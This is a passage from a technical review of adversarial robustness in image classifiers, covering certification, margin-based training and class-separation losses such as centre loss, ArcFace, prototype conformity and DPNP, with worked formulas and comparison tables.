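Randomised smoothing limits sensitivity without changing the architecture. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. However erratic the original network is, the shares of the vote then change slowly with the input. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the top two classes have shares $p_A$ and $p_B$, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is

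$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. Since the shares are estimates from a sample, the certificate holds only with high probability, and each prediction takes hundreds or thousands of evaluations of the network.

Certificates can also fail in practice. The power method, a standard way of computing a layer's largest singular value, approaches that value from below, so stopping early underestimates $L$ and inflates the radius. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in one certifier's reference code that let it certify a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that radius. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that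 rounding errors alone can invalidate a certificate that is correct in exact arithmetic. Someone who controls the weights can exploit this to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images. Standard attention layers also have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Using the bound to detect attacks

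Zhang and colleagues apply the same inequality in reverse. If an attacker pushes an input across the boundary with a change of at most $\epsilon$, the new label's logit can exceed the old label's by at most $L\epsilon$. A system that rejects every input with a logit margin of $L\epsilon$ or less will therefore catch every successful attack within the $\epsilon$ limit, but it will also reject unmodified inputs with equally small margins.

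On a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, their detector caught every attack within the budget, as the theorem requires. For ordinary networks they estimated $L$ locally, which gives a guarantee only for inputs where the estimate is high enough. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, one such detector on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network refused 93.6% of clean images, because hardly any had a logit margin large relative to the estimated sensitivity. Adversarial training cut the refusal rate to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

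### Training for a larger input margin

A training method can also aim at the input margin itself, without bounding the network's sensitivity everywhere. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, estimated it by dividing the logit gap by its slope at the input:

$$\tilde d(x) = \frac{|z_y(x) - z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla_x z_y(x) - \nabla_x z_j(x)\|_q}$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the one that measures the perturbation. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. The logit gap of the two-pixel classifier is linear around the image $(0.55, 0.45)$, with slopes of 4 and −4, so the estimate is $0.4/8 = 0.05$, which equals the true input margin. In a deep network, the slope can change on the way to the boundary, which can make the estimate far off. The training loss penalises every image whose estimate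 is below a target.

To save memory and time, Elsayed and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant when they compute each weight update, then recompute it at the next step. An update can therefore raise the logit gap, but it does not directly optimize for a smaller slope. On MNIST, they found almost no difference in accuracy between this shortcut and the exact calculation.

The margin loss is also applied at hidden layers, where it measures distance in that layer's features. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021), a survey, cautions that a larger margin in feature space does not necessarily mean a larger one in the input, because networks distort distances when they map inputs to features. Even so, on MNIST, the networks with a margin term at every layer withstood attacks better than those with one only at the input.

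The attacks used either a single gradient step or repeated steps. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.1, the margin-trained network was 44% accurate under the single-step attack, compared with 33% for the ordinary network. But the single-step attack and the loss both use the slope at the original image. A network that is flat right around its images and steep a little further out would have a low loss and withstand the single-step attack, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence of a larger input margin.

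Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, look for the boundary point nearest to the input $x$. This point is $x + \delta^*$, where $\delta^*$ is the shortest successful perturbation and its length is the input margin. Since $\delta^*$ depends on the weights, it isn't obvious how to adjust them to increase the margin. But the paper proves that, under smoothness conditions, the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights is a multiple of the gradient of the loss at $x + \delta^*$. Intuitively, lowering the loss at this point puts it on the correct side of the boundary, so the nearest boundary point is now further from $x$.

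For each correctly classified image, training goes as follows:

1. Run PGD with an initial budget to find a direction of attack.
2. Search along that direction, by repeated halving, for the point where the label changes.
3. If that point is closer than a set maximum, lower the cross-entropy there.

Each image thus gets its own maximum perturbation size. Standard adversarial training uses the same size for all of them, which Ding and colleagues show can be counterproductive. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.02 and training uses perturbations of size 0.08. The update may reduce the loss at 0.08 without making the model classify the perturbed image correctly, and the boundary at 0.02 can stay where it is or move closer to the image. If the perturbation size is smaller than the margin, the update raises a lower bound on the margin. Ding and colleagues tracked 500 CIFAR-10 training images and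 found that 37.8% still had an $\ell_2$ margin below 0.05 after adversarial training, compared with 20.4% after MMA training.

The effect on robust accuracy was smaller. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the main CIFAR-10 network had 47.18% robust accuracy, compared with 46.47% for a network with standard adversarial training. The advantage was larger at 16/255 (18.91% against 12.33%), but both networks failed on most images at that budget. TRADES, a form of adversarial training with separate loss terms for accuracy and stability, reached 52.92% at 8/255.

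For these figures, Ding and colleagues counted an image as robust only if 320 PGD attacks all failed on it. Under AutoAttack, which combines four different attacks, the MMA network's robust accuracy drops to 41.44%, while the TRADES network stays at about 53%. The PGD attacks therefore missed failures that AutoAttack found. The researchers had noticed that training only at the boundary made the loss very flat around each image, which made it harder for PGD to find the nearest boundary point. They added the loss on clean images to counteract this, but the AutoAttack result suggests that the problem remained.

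*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) continues this work with DyART, a method that tracks how fast the decision boundary moves relative to each training image. Under adversarial training, the boundary can move toward some images while it moves away from others. DyART prioritizes the images with the smallest margins, and the boundary moves toward fewer of the images with margins below 8/255. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes the loss as a combination of a term for correct classification and one for the input margin.

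A DyART network on RobustBench has 93.69% clean accuracy and 63.89% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its robust accuracy is far higher than MMA's, though the DyART network is larger. Two adversarially trained networks with the same architecture as DyART's reach 67.3% and 67.7% under the same attack, but their clean accuracies are more than a percentage point lower. Training directly for input margin is therefore competitive with other forms of adversarial training but hasn't made them obsolete.

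### When the logit margin ranks inputs correctly

Finding the boundary for every input is expensive, whereas the logit margin is free. Ngnawé and colleagues asked whether the logit margin could at least show which inputs are most fragile. They call a network margin-consistent if the input margin $d_{in}$ and the logit margin $d_{out}$ put all inputs in the same order:

$$d_{in}(x_1) \le d_{in}(x_2) \iff d_{out}(x_1) \le d_{out}(x_2)$$

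They prove that this condition holds exactly when fragile inputs can be detected perfectly, meaning that for every budget $\epsilon$ some logit-margin threshold separates the inputs an attacker can flip from those that are safe. For example, the condition fails if one image has an input margin of 0.02 and a logit margin of 3, while another has an input margin of 0.05 and a logit margin of 1. At a budget of 0.03, only the first is vulnerable, but any threshold that flags it also flags the second.

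They tested 32 robustly trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, most of them from RobustBench. They estimated input margins for all 10,000 test images with AutoAttack's FAB attack, without limiting the size of the change. As a check, they compared the share of correctly labelled images with a margin above 8/255 to the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. On average, the two differed by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

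They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of image pairs that the two margins rank the same way minus the share ranked in opposite ways. The correlation reached 0.86, which means the margins agreed on about 93% of pairs, and it was at least 0.68 for all but two networks.

The exceptions were the MMA network, at 0.28, and the DyART network, at 0.43, both trained specifically for larger input margins. In these two, a threshold that catches 95% of the vulnerable images also flags about 83% of the safe ones, compared with 12% to 33% in the other networks. Architecture doesn't explain DyART's low score, since five other CIFAR-10 networks of the same design scored between 0.73 and 0.78. Perhaps training for larger input margins moves the boundary away from an image without widening its logit gap in proportion, but two networks are too few to tell.

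The features of these two networks still contained much of the missing information. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network on 5,000 training images to predict the input margin from the feature vector. Its predictions had rank correlations with the input margin of 0.57 for MMA and 0.62 for DyART. So even when the logit margin is a poor guide to an image's input margin, the image's position in feature space can be a better one.

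A Lipschitz bound implies that $d_{out} \le L\,d_{in}$, which limits how large the logit margin can be but not how small, so it doesn't guarantee consistency. With $L = 1$, one image can have an input margin of 0.1 and a logit margin of 0.09, while another has 0.5 and 0.05. Both satisfy the bound, but the image with the larger input margin has the smaller logit margin. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency arises when the feature extractor preserves distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary. This condition is stronger than a Lipschitz bound because it also prevents the network from compressing those directions. They note that consistency may be lost if training continues until neural collapse, when each class's features shrink to a single point.

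*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) applies margin consistency to microscope slides of lung tumours. Some adversarial training methods use the logit margin to choose which images to attack, according to *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026).

None of this shows that enlarging feature margins makes a network robust, because the correlation compares different images within one trained network with fixed weights. Training for a larger margin changes the weights, and can increase the network's sensitivity along with the margin. The networks in the study were also already robust, nearly all through adversarial training, and Ngnawé and colleagues found that the correlation's strength didn't depend on robust accuracy.

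A network can be perfectly margin-consistent and still very fragile. In any linear classifier with two classes, the logit margin is a fixed multiple of the input margin, so ranking inputs by either margin always gives the same order. The pixel-adding classifier of Fawzi and colleagues is a linear classifier of this kind, and its input margin shrinks toward zero as the constant $a$ approaches zero.

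## Training losses that pull classes apart

Separation losses are designed to increase the feature margin. None of their formulas limits how fast the features change with the input, so a wider margin may not make a classifier harder to fool. Only experiments with attacks, covered later, can show whether it does. The formulas do determine how training moves the features, and in a few cases that movement differs from the published description.

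Several of these losses come from face recognition, where a system must tell apart people who were not in its training data, so it needs features that group well by person. Below, $h$ is the feature vector of one example, $y$ is its true class, $C$ is the number of classes and $c_j$ is the centre of class $j$.

### Centre loss

Centre loss penalises each example for its squared distance from the centre of its own class:

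$$L_{\text{centre}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|h - c_y\|^2$$

The gradient with respect to $h$ is $h - c_y$, so each training step pulls the feature vector straight toward its centre, and pulls harder the further away it is. The centres move as well. If a batch contains $n_j$ examples of class $j$, the centre shifts by

$$\alpha\,\frac{\sum (h - c_j)}{1 + n_j}$$

where the sum runs over those examples and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. For example, with a centre at 0, two features at 2 and 4, and $\alpha = 0.5$, the centre moves to 1, part of the way to the mean of 3.

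Centre loss does not push classes apart. Used alone, it has a trivial solution in which all features and centres sit at the same point, and Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* that training does collapse this way. The usual remedy is to minimise $\mathrm{CE} + \lambda L_{\text{centre}}$ and rely on cross-entropy to keep the classes distinct. The two terms then conflict, because cross-entropy can always fall further if the features grow longer, while centre loss restrains their growth. The centres only follow the features, so centres that start close together tend to stay close.

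Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018), in *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*, trained a small network on MNIST with $\lambda = 1$ and plotted its features. The classes were tighter and further apart than with cross-entropy alone.

### Contrastive and triplet losses

These losses need no centres, because they compare examples directly. For two examples whose features are a distance $d$ apart, the contrastive loss is

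$$\tfrac{1}{2}d^2 \ \text{(same class)}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\ m - d)^2 \ \text{(different classes)}$$

With a margin $m$ of 2, two examples of different classes add 0.125 to the loss at distance 1.5 and nothing at distance 2.5. The loss pulls examples of the same class together at any distance, so the pull stops only when they all lie at the same point.

The triplet loss takes an anchor $h_a$, a positive example $h_p$ of the same class and a negative example $h_n$ of another class:

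$$\max\left(0,\ m + \|h_a - h_p\|^2 - \|h_a - h_n\|^2\right)$$

The triplet loss is zero when the negative is further from the anchor than the positive by at least $m$ in squared distance. A class can therefore stay wide, provided the other classes are further away. As with cross-entropy, the network can reduce this loss by scaling up its features, which doesn't make it more robust. Suppose $m = 1$, the positive is 2 away and the negative is 2.1 away. The loss is $1 + 4 - 4.41 = 0.59$. If the network multiplies all its features by ten, the loss falls to zero, but the attacker needs the same change to the input as before. Face recognition systems often prevent this by fixing the length of the feature vectors. The contrastive loss is less prone to the problem, because scaling up the features increases the loss for every same-class pair.

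The bigger practical problem is the number of pairs and triplets to compare. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form about 1.25 billion pairs and 11 trillion triplets, so training uses a tiny sample of them. Many of the sampled triplets already have zero loss. Pang and colleagues say that using pairs and triplets causes slow convergence and instability.

### Angular margins

Without its constant, a logit is $w_j^\top h = \|w_j\|\,\|h\| \cos\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the feature vector and the weight vector of class $j$. Angular-margin losses keep the cross-entropy formula but make the true class's angle count for more during training. L-Softmax (large-margin softmax) replaces $\cos\theta_y$ with $\cos(m\theta_y)$ for a whole number $m$, at least for angles up to $180°/m$, and continues it beyond that with another decreasing function. ArcFace, a later loss for face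 recognition, sets the lengths of all weight and feature vectors to 1, adds a margin $m$ to the angle and multiplies the cosines by a constant $s$:

$$L_{\text{Arc}} = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Suppose two class weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles, and a feature vector lies between them at an angle $\theta_y$ from the true class's weight vector. Ordinary softmax gives the true class the higher logit whenever $\theta_y$ is below 45°. With an ArcFace margin of 0.5 radians, or 28.6°, the true class has the higher logit only if $\theta_y + 28.6° < 90° - \theta_y$, which means $\theta_y < 30.7°$. L-Softmax with $m = 2$ requires $2\theta_y < 90° - \theta_y$, or $\theta_y < 30°$. If training succeeds, either loss leaves an empty wedge of about 30° between the classes. The margin is used only in training,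 so at test time the classifier compares the ordinary cosines and the boundary is back at 45°, in the middle of the wedge.

Zarei-Sabzevar and Harati (2025), in *A Deep Positive-Negative Prototype Approach to Integrated Prototypical Discriminative Learning*, object that the margin needs careful tuning and that these losses don't account for the spread within a class. ArcFace also has a problem specific to robustness, because it discards the length of the feature vector. An attacker who can move the vector by a distance of 1 can turn it by at most 5.7° if its length is 10, but by as much as 30° if its length is 2. The same angular margin can therefore be safe or unsafe depending on the vector's length, which the loss does not constrain.

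### The prototype conformity loss

The loss that Mustafa and colleagues proposed along with their argument about reachable sets combines a pull with two explicit pushes:

$$L_{PC} = \|h - c_y\|^2 - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \ne y}\left(\|h - c_j\|^2 + \|c_y - c_j\|^2\right)$$

The first term of the loss pulls the feature vector toward its own class centre, the second pushes it away from the other centres, and the third pushes the centres away from one another. The centres are trainable. When multiplied out, the formula does not give the compact, widely separated classes that Mustafa and colleagues describe.

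Let $\bar c$ be the mean of the other classes' centres. Then

$$\|h - c_y\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2h^\top c_y + \|c_y\|^2$$

$$\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \ne y}\|h - c_j\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2h^\top \bar c + \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \ne y}\|c_j\|^2$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes $\|h\|^2$. With the distances between centres included, the whole loss is

$$L_{PC} = -2h^\top(c_y - \bar c) + 2c_y^\top \bar c - \frac{2}{C-1}\sum_{j \ne y}\|c_j\|^2$$

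Only the first term contains $h$, and it is linear in $h$. The gradient is therefore the same everywhere:

$$\nabla_h L_{PC} = -2(c_y - \bar c)$$

The gradient printed in the paper still contains $h$, but the feature terms cancel and leave this constant vector. Gradient descent moves every feature vector of a class in the direction from the mean of the other centres to that class's centre, and keeps moving it past that centre.

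The effect appears even with two classes and a single feature. Suppose the first class has its centre at 1 and the second at −1. An example of the first class whose feature is exactly at its centre has a loss of $0 - (4 + 4) = -8$. If the feature is at 3, the loss is $4 - (16 + 4) = -16$, and at 10 it is $81 - (121 + 4) = -44$. The loss keeps falling as the feature moves past its own centre, away from the other class.

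The term as printed therefore does not make a class compact. Two examples of one class that are 5 apart get the same push and remain 5 apart. Fisher's criterion can still rise. In the earlier example, with class A at 0 and 2 and class B at 6 and 8, it was 18. Moving both B points another 10 to the right raises it to 128 without making either class narrower.

The loss also has no minimum. Doubling all the features and centres changes the value in the example from −8 to −32, and scaling them further lowers it without limit. Cross-entropy, which Mustafa and colleagues add to the loss, doesn't prevent this because it also falls as correctly classified features grow longer. Something else must limit the growth, such as normalisation layers, weight decay or the end of training.

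This holds for the formula as published. Code that gave the push a smaller weight than the pull would behave differently. With a weight $\beta < 1$ on $\|h - c_j\|^2$, a term $(1-\beta)\|h\|^2$ survives, and the loss has a minimum at

$$h = c_y + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}(c_y - \bar c)$$

In the two-class example with $\beta = 1/2$, that point is 3. The features of the class would then gather at that single point, beyond their centre. The published training algorithm applies one weight to the whole loss, so adjusting that weight does not change the balance between pull and push.

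Mustafa and colleagues' plots show clusters, which may be partly because they train with plain cross-entropy for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 before they introduce the new loss. They explain in the instructions for their code that this first stage helps clusters form faster. The plots cannot show whether a class has contracted, because they were made with t-SNE, a two-dimensional projection that doesn't preserve the widths of clusters.

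The method also applies the loss at several depths. At each chosen layer, a small auxiliary branch averages the layer's output over the image and in some cases passes it through an additional linear layer. The loss is then computed on the resulting vector, using separate centres for each branch. In the 110-layer network for CIFAR, two branches take their input from the last two groups of convolutional layers, and a third copy of the loss is applied to a later layer with 1,024 features. The loss had its largest effect in the deeper layers. When Mustafa and colleagues applied it only to early layers, the deep features of different classes stayed mixed. A branch with trainable weights can do some of the separating itself, so the hidden layer beneath it may be less well separated than the branch's output.

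### How far apart centres can be

Class centres learned during training can collapse together or diverge. Fixing them before training prevents both problems, and they can then be placed as far apart as possible.

Let $u_1, \dots, u_C$ be vectors of length 1, one for each class. The squared length of their sum can't be negative, so

$$0 \le \Big\|\sum_i u_i\Big\|^2 = C + \sum_{i \ne j} u_i^\top u_j$$

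The last sum has $C(C-1)$ terms, each the cosine of the angle between two of the vectors. If all these cosines equal the same number $t$, the inequality becomes $C + C(C-1)t \ge 0$, or

$$t \ge -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

Allowing unequal cosines cannot bring the largest one below this bound, because the average cosine obeys the same bound and the largest is at least the average. Vectors that reach the bound must sum to zero. Subtracting the mean of the $C$ standard unit vectors, $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ and so on, from each of them produces such a set. The resulting vectors have squared length $(C-1)/C$ and pairwise inner products of $-1/C$, so the cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$.

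For three classes, the cosine is −1/2, which is an angle of 120°, and the centres form an equilateral triangle. In two dimensions they can be $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. For ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is only 96.4°. For a hundred classes, the angle is 90.6°. In general, the centres form a regular simplex, which needs at least $C-1$ dimensions for $C$ classes.

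If each centre has length $s$, the distance between any two is $s\sqrt{2C/(C-1)}$. Ten centres of length 10 are 14.9 apart.

A network whose last operation is a ReLU can't put its features on these centres. All its features are zero or positive, so no two feature vectors can be more than 90° apart. Xu and colleagues therefore use PReLU, a variant that lets negative values through.

### Losses with fixed centres

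Pang and colleagues' network of 2018, described earlier, already had fixed simplex centres $\mu_j$, and computed each logit as minus half the squared distance to a centre. Inside the softmax, though, the term $\|h\|^2$ appears in every logit and cancels, much as it does in the prototype conformity loss. Since the centres all have the same length, what remains is

$$-\log \frac{e^{h^\top \mu_y}}{\sum_j e^{h^\top \mu_j}}$$

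which is ordinary cross-entropy with frozen weights. It places no limit on how far a feature vector may travel past its centre.

In their 2019 paper, Pang and colleagues trace the problem to the softmax itself, which makes the loss depend only on differences between logits. Near a boundary between two classes, the points with equal cross-entropy form approximately flat sheets parallel to the boundary, so features can spread out along a sheet at no cost. Their replacement, the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, drops the softmax:

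$$L_{MMC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|h - \mu_y\|^2$$

This is centre loss with fixed centres. Points of equal loss now lie on spheres around the centre, and a low loss confines the features to a small ball. The loss needs no term to push classes apart, because the construction already sets the distances between the centres. The paper gives each centre vector a length of 10.

Pang and colleagues build the centres one at a time. The first is $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$, and they choose each later one to have the right inner product with all the earlier ones, so the centre of class $i$ uses at most the first $i$ coordinates. With 64 features and ten classes, more than fifty features are zero in every centre. Xu and colleagues call this structural redundancy and suggest that it can cause underfitting. They tested it with a linear network on 2,000 shrunken MNIST images. Adding features left accuracy flat with the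 simplex centres but improved it with Xu and colleagues' centres. But a linear network can reproduce the same decisions with either set of centres, so the gap must come from what the network learned in ten epochs, not from a limit on what it can represent.

Xu and colleagues' own centres are orthogonal vectors with entries of equal size. The construction doubles a matrix repeatedly:

$$M^{(t)} = \begin{pmatrix} M^{(t-1)} & -M^{(t-1)} \\ M^{(t-1)} & M^{(t-1)} \end{pmatrix}$$

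Starting from the single number 1, two doublings give four columns, of which the first three are $(1,1,1,1)$, $(-1,1,-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1,1,1)$. These could serve as the centres for three classes, and every feature is nonzero in every centre. The distance between centres is $\sqrt2\,s$, slightly smaller than for a regular simplex centred at the origin. For ten classes and $s = 10$ it is 14.1 instead of 14.9, and the difference shrinks as the number of classes grows. The difference comes entirely from the position of the origin, since orthogonal vectors of equal length also form a regular simplex around their own mean.

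Ali, Migliorati and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training*, use the plainest orthogonal centres there are, $\mu e_i$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The number of features equals the number of classes, and the predicted class is simply the largest feature. Their loss gives each class a target cloud as well as a centre, a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. If the features of class $i$ in the current batch have mean $m_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$, that class contributes

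$$\log\frac{\sigma^{2C}}{|\Sigma_i|} - C + \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_i}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\|\mu e_i - m_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

which is twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The last term pulls the class mean to its target. The others penalise a class that is too wide and also one that is too narrow. In one dimension with $\sigma = 1$, a variance of 4 costs 1.61 and a variance of 1/4 costs 0.64, so a class has no incentive to collapse to a point.

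Ali and colleagues add a term for the kurtosis $K$, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. They print it as $\lambda(K - 3)$, which keeps falling as $K$ drops below 3, so it favours tails lighter than Gaussian ones. Even so, removing the term lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.97% to 79.33%.

This loss needs reliable statistics from each batch, which is its weak point. Most of the experiments use batches of 200 images, which for CIFAR-100 means about two images per class. The full covariance of two points has determinant zero, so the logarithm in the formula is undefined and the loss can't be computed without some approximation. Even on CIFAR-10, batches of 50 cut accuracy to 77.33%.

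Equal spacing also takes no account of how similar some classes are. When Ali and colleagues plotted the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 9, the similar digits 0 and 9 lay closer together than 0 and 1 with cross-entropy, but not with the simplex loss. This effect is intended, but Xu and colleagues concede that assuming orthogonal centres becomes unreasonable with thousands of fine-grained categories.

### Learned centres with a push that fades

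Zarei-Sabzevar and Harati return to learned centres. They point out that a class's weight vector in the final layer often points in a different direction from its centre, and they use one vector for both. For one example, their loss is

$$\mathrm{CE} + \frac{\lambda_1}{2}\|h - c_y\|_2^2 - \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\|h - c_n\|_{1/2}^{1/2} - \frac{\lambda_3}{2C}\sum_j \|c_j - c_{n(j)}\|_{1/2}^{1/2}$$

Here $c_n$ is the nearest other-class centre to the example, $c_{n(j)}$ is the centre nearest to $c_j$, and $\|v\|_{1/2}^{1/2}$ is the sum of the square roots of the absolute values of the coordinates of $v$. The method is called DPNP, for deep positive-negative prototypes.

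The square root's slope falls from 1 at a gap of 0.25 to 0.25 at a gap of 4, so the push weakens with distance while the squared pull strengthens. Far from the centre the pull is always stronger, which gives the features a finite equilibrium that the published prototype conformity loss lacks. Rescaling every centre to a length of 40 at the start of each epoch stops the centres from moving outward indefinitely.

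### Measured separation

Zarei-Sabzevar and Harati compared several losses on CIFAR-10, using an ordinary ResNet-18 with 512 features and a smaller version with 3 features. The separation ratio in the table is related to Fisher's criterion. For each class, it divides the distance from its centre to the nearest other class centre by the average distance of the class's examples from their own centre, then averages the results over classes. Constrained centre loss is a variant of centre loss that keeps centres and weights at a fixed length.

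| Loss | Smallest angle, 512 features | Ratio | Accuracy | Smallest angle, 3 features | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 69.6° | 1.26 | 93.81% | 51.8° | 3.17 | 92.90% |
| Centre loss | 39.2° | 1.77 | 93.87% | 50.2° | 5.77 | 92.96% |
| Constrained centre loss | 34.6° | 1.33 | 94.72% | 23.7° | 11.25 | 92.17% |
| DPNP without the pushes | 82.4° | 1.94 | 95.16% | 40.1° | 13.70 | 93.78% |
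| DPNP | 91.8° | 2.03 | 95.40% | 63.7° | 17.55 | 94.18% |

DPNP comes near the geometric limits on angular separation. Ten directions can be spaced at most 96.4° apart when there are enough dimensions, and about 66.1° apart in three dimensions. On CIFAR-100 with 512 features, DPNP's smallest angle was 84.4°, compared with 50.3° for cross-entropy and a limit of 90.6°.

In the rest of the table, separation and accuracy match less closely. Constrained centre loss has the smallest angles but is still more accurate than cross-entropy with 512 features. Some of this may be an artefact, since the angles for cross-entropy are between weight vectors and those for the two centre losses are between separately stored centres. Angles also depend on the origin, so adding the same vector to every feature changes the angles but not the distances. DPNP's separation ratio is almost nine times higher with 3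 features than with 512, but its accuracy is lower, and the 3-feature network has less than half the weights. Separation ratios are therefore of little use for comparing different architectures.

Ali and colleagues measured the ratio of the distance between examples of different classes to the distance between examples of the same class. A ratio of 1 means no separation. Their loss raised the ratio from 3.1 to 18.5 on MNIST, from 1.7 to 2.9 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and from 1.6 to 2.3 on CIFAR-100 with a larger network. With $\mu = 70$ and $\sigma = 1$, a network that matched its targets exactly would score about 22 for ten classes. The MNIST network comes close to that, but the CIFAR-10 network scores far lower. A modest share of misplaced images would be enough to explain the CIFAR-10 shortfall, because an image at the wrong centre is about 99 away from its own, while two examples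 drawn from the same target distribution are typically 4.5 apart.

### Measured clean accuracy

The next table compares each loss with cross-entropy in the same study. All the networks saw only unperturbed images in training.

| Loss | Source | Network | CIFAR-10: cross-entropy → new loss | CIFAR-100: cross-entropy → new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre loss | Agarwal and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 94.97% → 94.52% | 75.13% → 76.91% |
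| Centre loss, several layers | Mustafa and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 90.80% → 86.29% | 72.6% → 67.8% |
| Contrastive, several layers | Mustafa and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 90.80% → 86.9% | 72.6% → 67.1% |
| Triplet, several layers | Mustafa and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 90.80% → 89.75% | 72.6% → 68.1% |
| Prototype conformity | Mustafa and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 90.80% → 90.45% | 72.6% → 71.9% |
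| Max-Mahalanobis centre | Pang and colleagues | ResNet-32 | 92.9% → 92.7% | 72.9% → 71.9% |
| Orthogonal centres | Xu and colleagues | ResNet-32 | 93.27% → 92.62% | not reported |
| Gaussian simplex | Ali and colleagues | Shake-Shake | 95.78% → 96.19% | 76.30% → 76.53% |
| DPNP | Zarei-Sabzevar and Harati | ResNet-18 | 93.81% → 95.40% | 75.12% → 79.01% |

Fixed centres lower accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Pang and colleagues also tried centres in random directions, which reached 92.3% on CIFAR-10, so the exact simplex arrangement hardly matters for accuracy. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly orthogonal.

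Centre loss is more erratic. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on seven combinations of network and dataset, training five networks for each, and average accuracy fell in five of the seven. The largest drop was from 73.33% to 69.10%, with a VGG-19 on CIFAR-100. Multi-layer versions of centre, contrastive and triplet loss lowered accuracy by up to 5.5 points, but the contrastive and triplet networks also lacked the usual final layer, so the loss was not the only difference.

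The reported drop in accuracy from using the prototype conformity loss varies by source. The extended paper reports a drop of 0.35 points on CIFAR-10. The page for the released code lists 92.15% for cross-entropy and 89.55% for the new loss, a drop of 2.6 points.

Some of the gains are also smaller when measured against stronger baselines. With a ResNet-18, the Gaussian simplex loss raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 78.59% to 82.97%, but other groups get 94% to 95% from the same architecture with plain cross-entropy, so the baseline was poorly trained. DPNP's 95.40% on CIFAR-10 is 1.6 points above its own baseline but only 0.4 above Agarwal and colleagues' cross-entropy network. Its CIFAR-100 gain is better supported, because the two groups' ResNet-18 baselines agree to within 0.01 points and DPNP is almost 4 points above both.

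## Training on mixtures of two classes

Separation losses apply only to real examples, so they don't directly constrain what a network does between the classes. Another family of methods trains the network on inputs between the classes, made by blending two examples of different classes, and teaches it to output the proportions. Tokozume, Ushiku and Harada (2017) argue in *Learning from Between-Class Examples for Deep Sound Recognition* that this pushes the classes apart, even though the loss includes no distance between features. They call the method between-class learning and extended it from sounds to images in the same year.

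### What a network does with a blend

The argument assumes that if 80% of a blend comes from class A and 20% from class B, its features lie about a fifth of the way from A's features to B's. Tokozume and colleagues mixed dog barks with rain in these proportions and plotted the features from a network with ordinary training. The blends lay between the two classes, like the half-and-half image blends described earlier. Byfield, Poulett and colleagues (2023), in *MedISure*, saw the same pattern in a classifier for brain scans, where blends of scans with and without a tumour filled the gap between the classes. All these plots are projections to a few dimensions, so they support the assumption only roughly.

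Even if a blend's features lie between those of its two classes, the network's output may not. *RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) made 20 blends of each of 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes. A network with ordinary training gave confident predictions at every ratio, so its prediction must jump from one class to another at some ratio. Byfield and colleagues located this jump for every pairing of a test scan with a tumour and one without. On average, the jump was close to the even blend in a classifier with 97% accuracy, but at about 30:70 in one with 71% accuracy.

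If two classes overlap in feature space, many blends of the two have the same features as a pure example of one class. Any final layer gives the same output for such a blend and the pure example, so the proportions it predicts must be wrong for at least one of them.

### Why learning the proportions should separate the classes

Suppose a network computes one feature that is linear in the input, and the feature is normally distributed within each class with standard deviation 1. If we blend one input from each class in equal parts, the blend's feature is the average of two independent values, so it has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/4 + 1/4} \approx 0.71$ around the midpoint between the class means. Dividing 0.71 by the distance between the means gives the typical error in estimating the blend's proportions from its feature value.

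| Distance between centres | Fisher's criterion | Even blends within 1 of A's centre | Typical error in the proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 4 | 8 | 8% | 0.18 |
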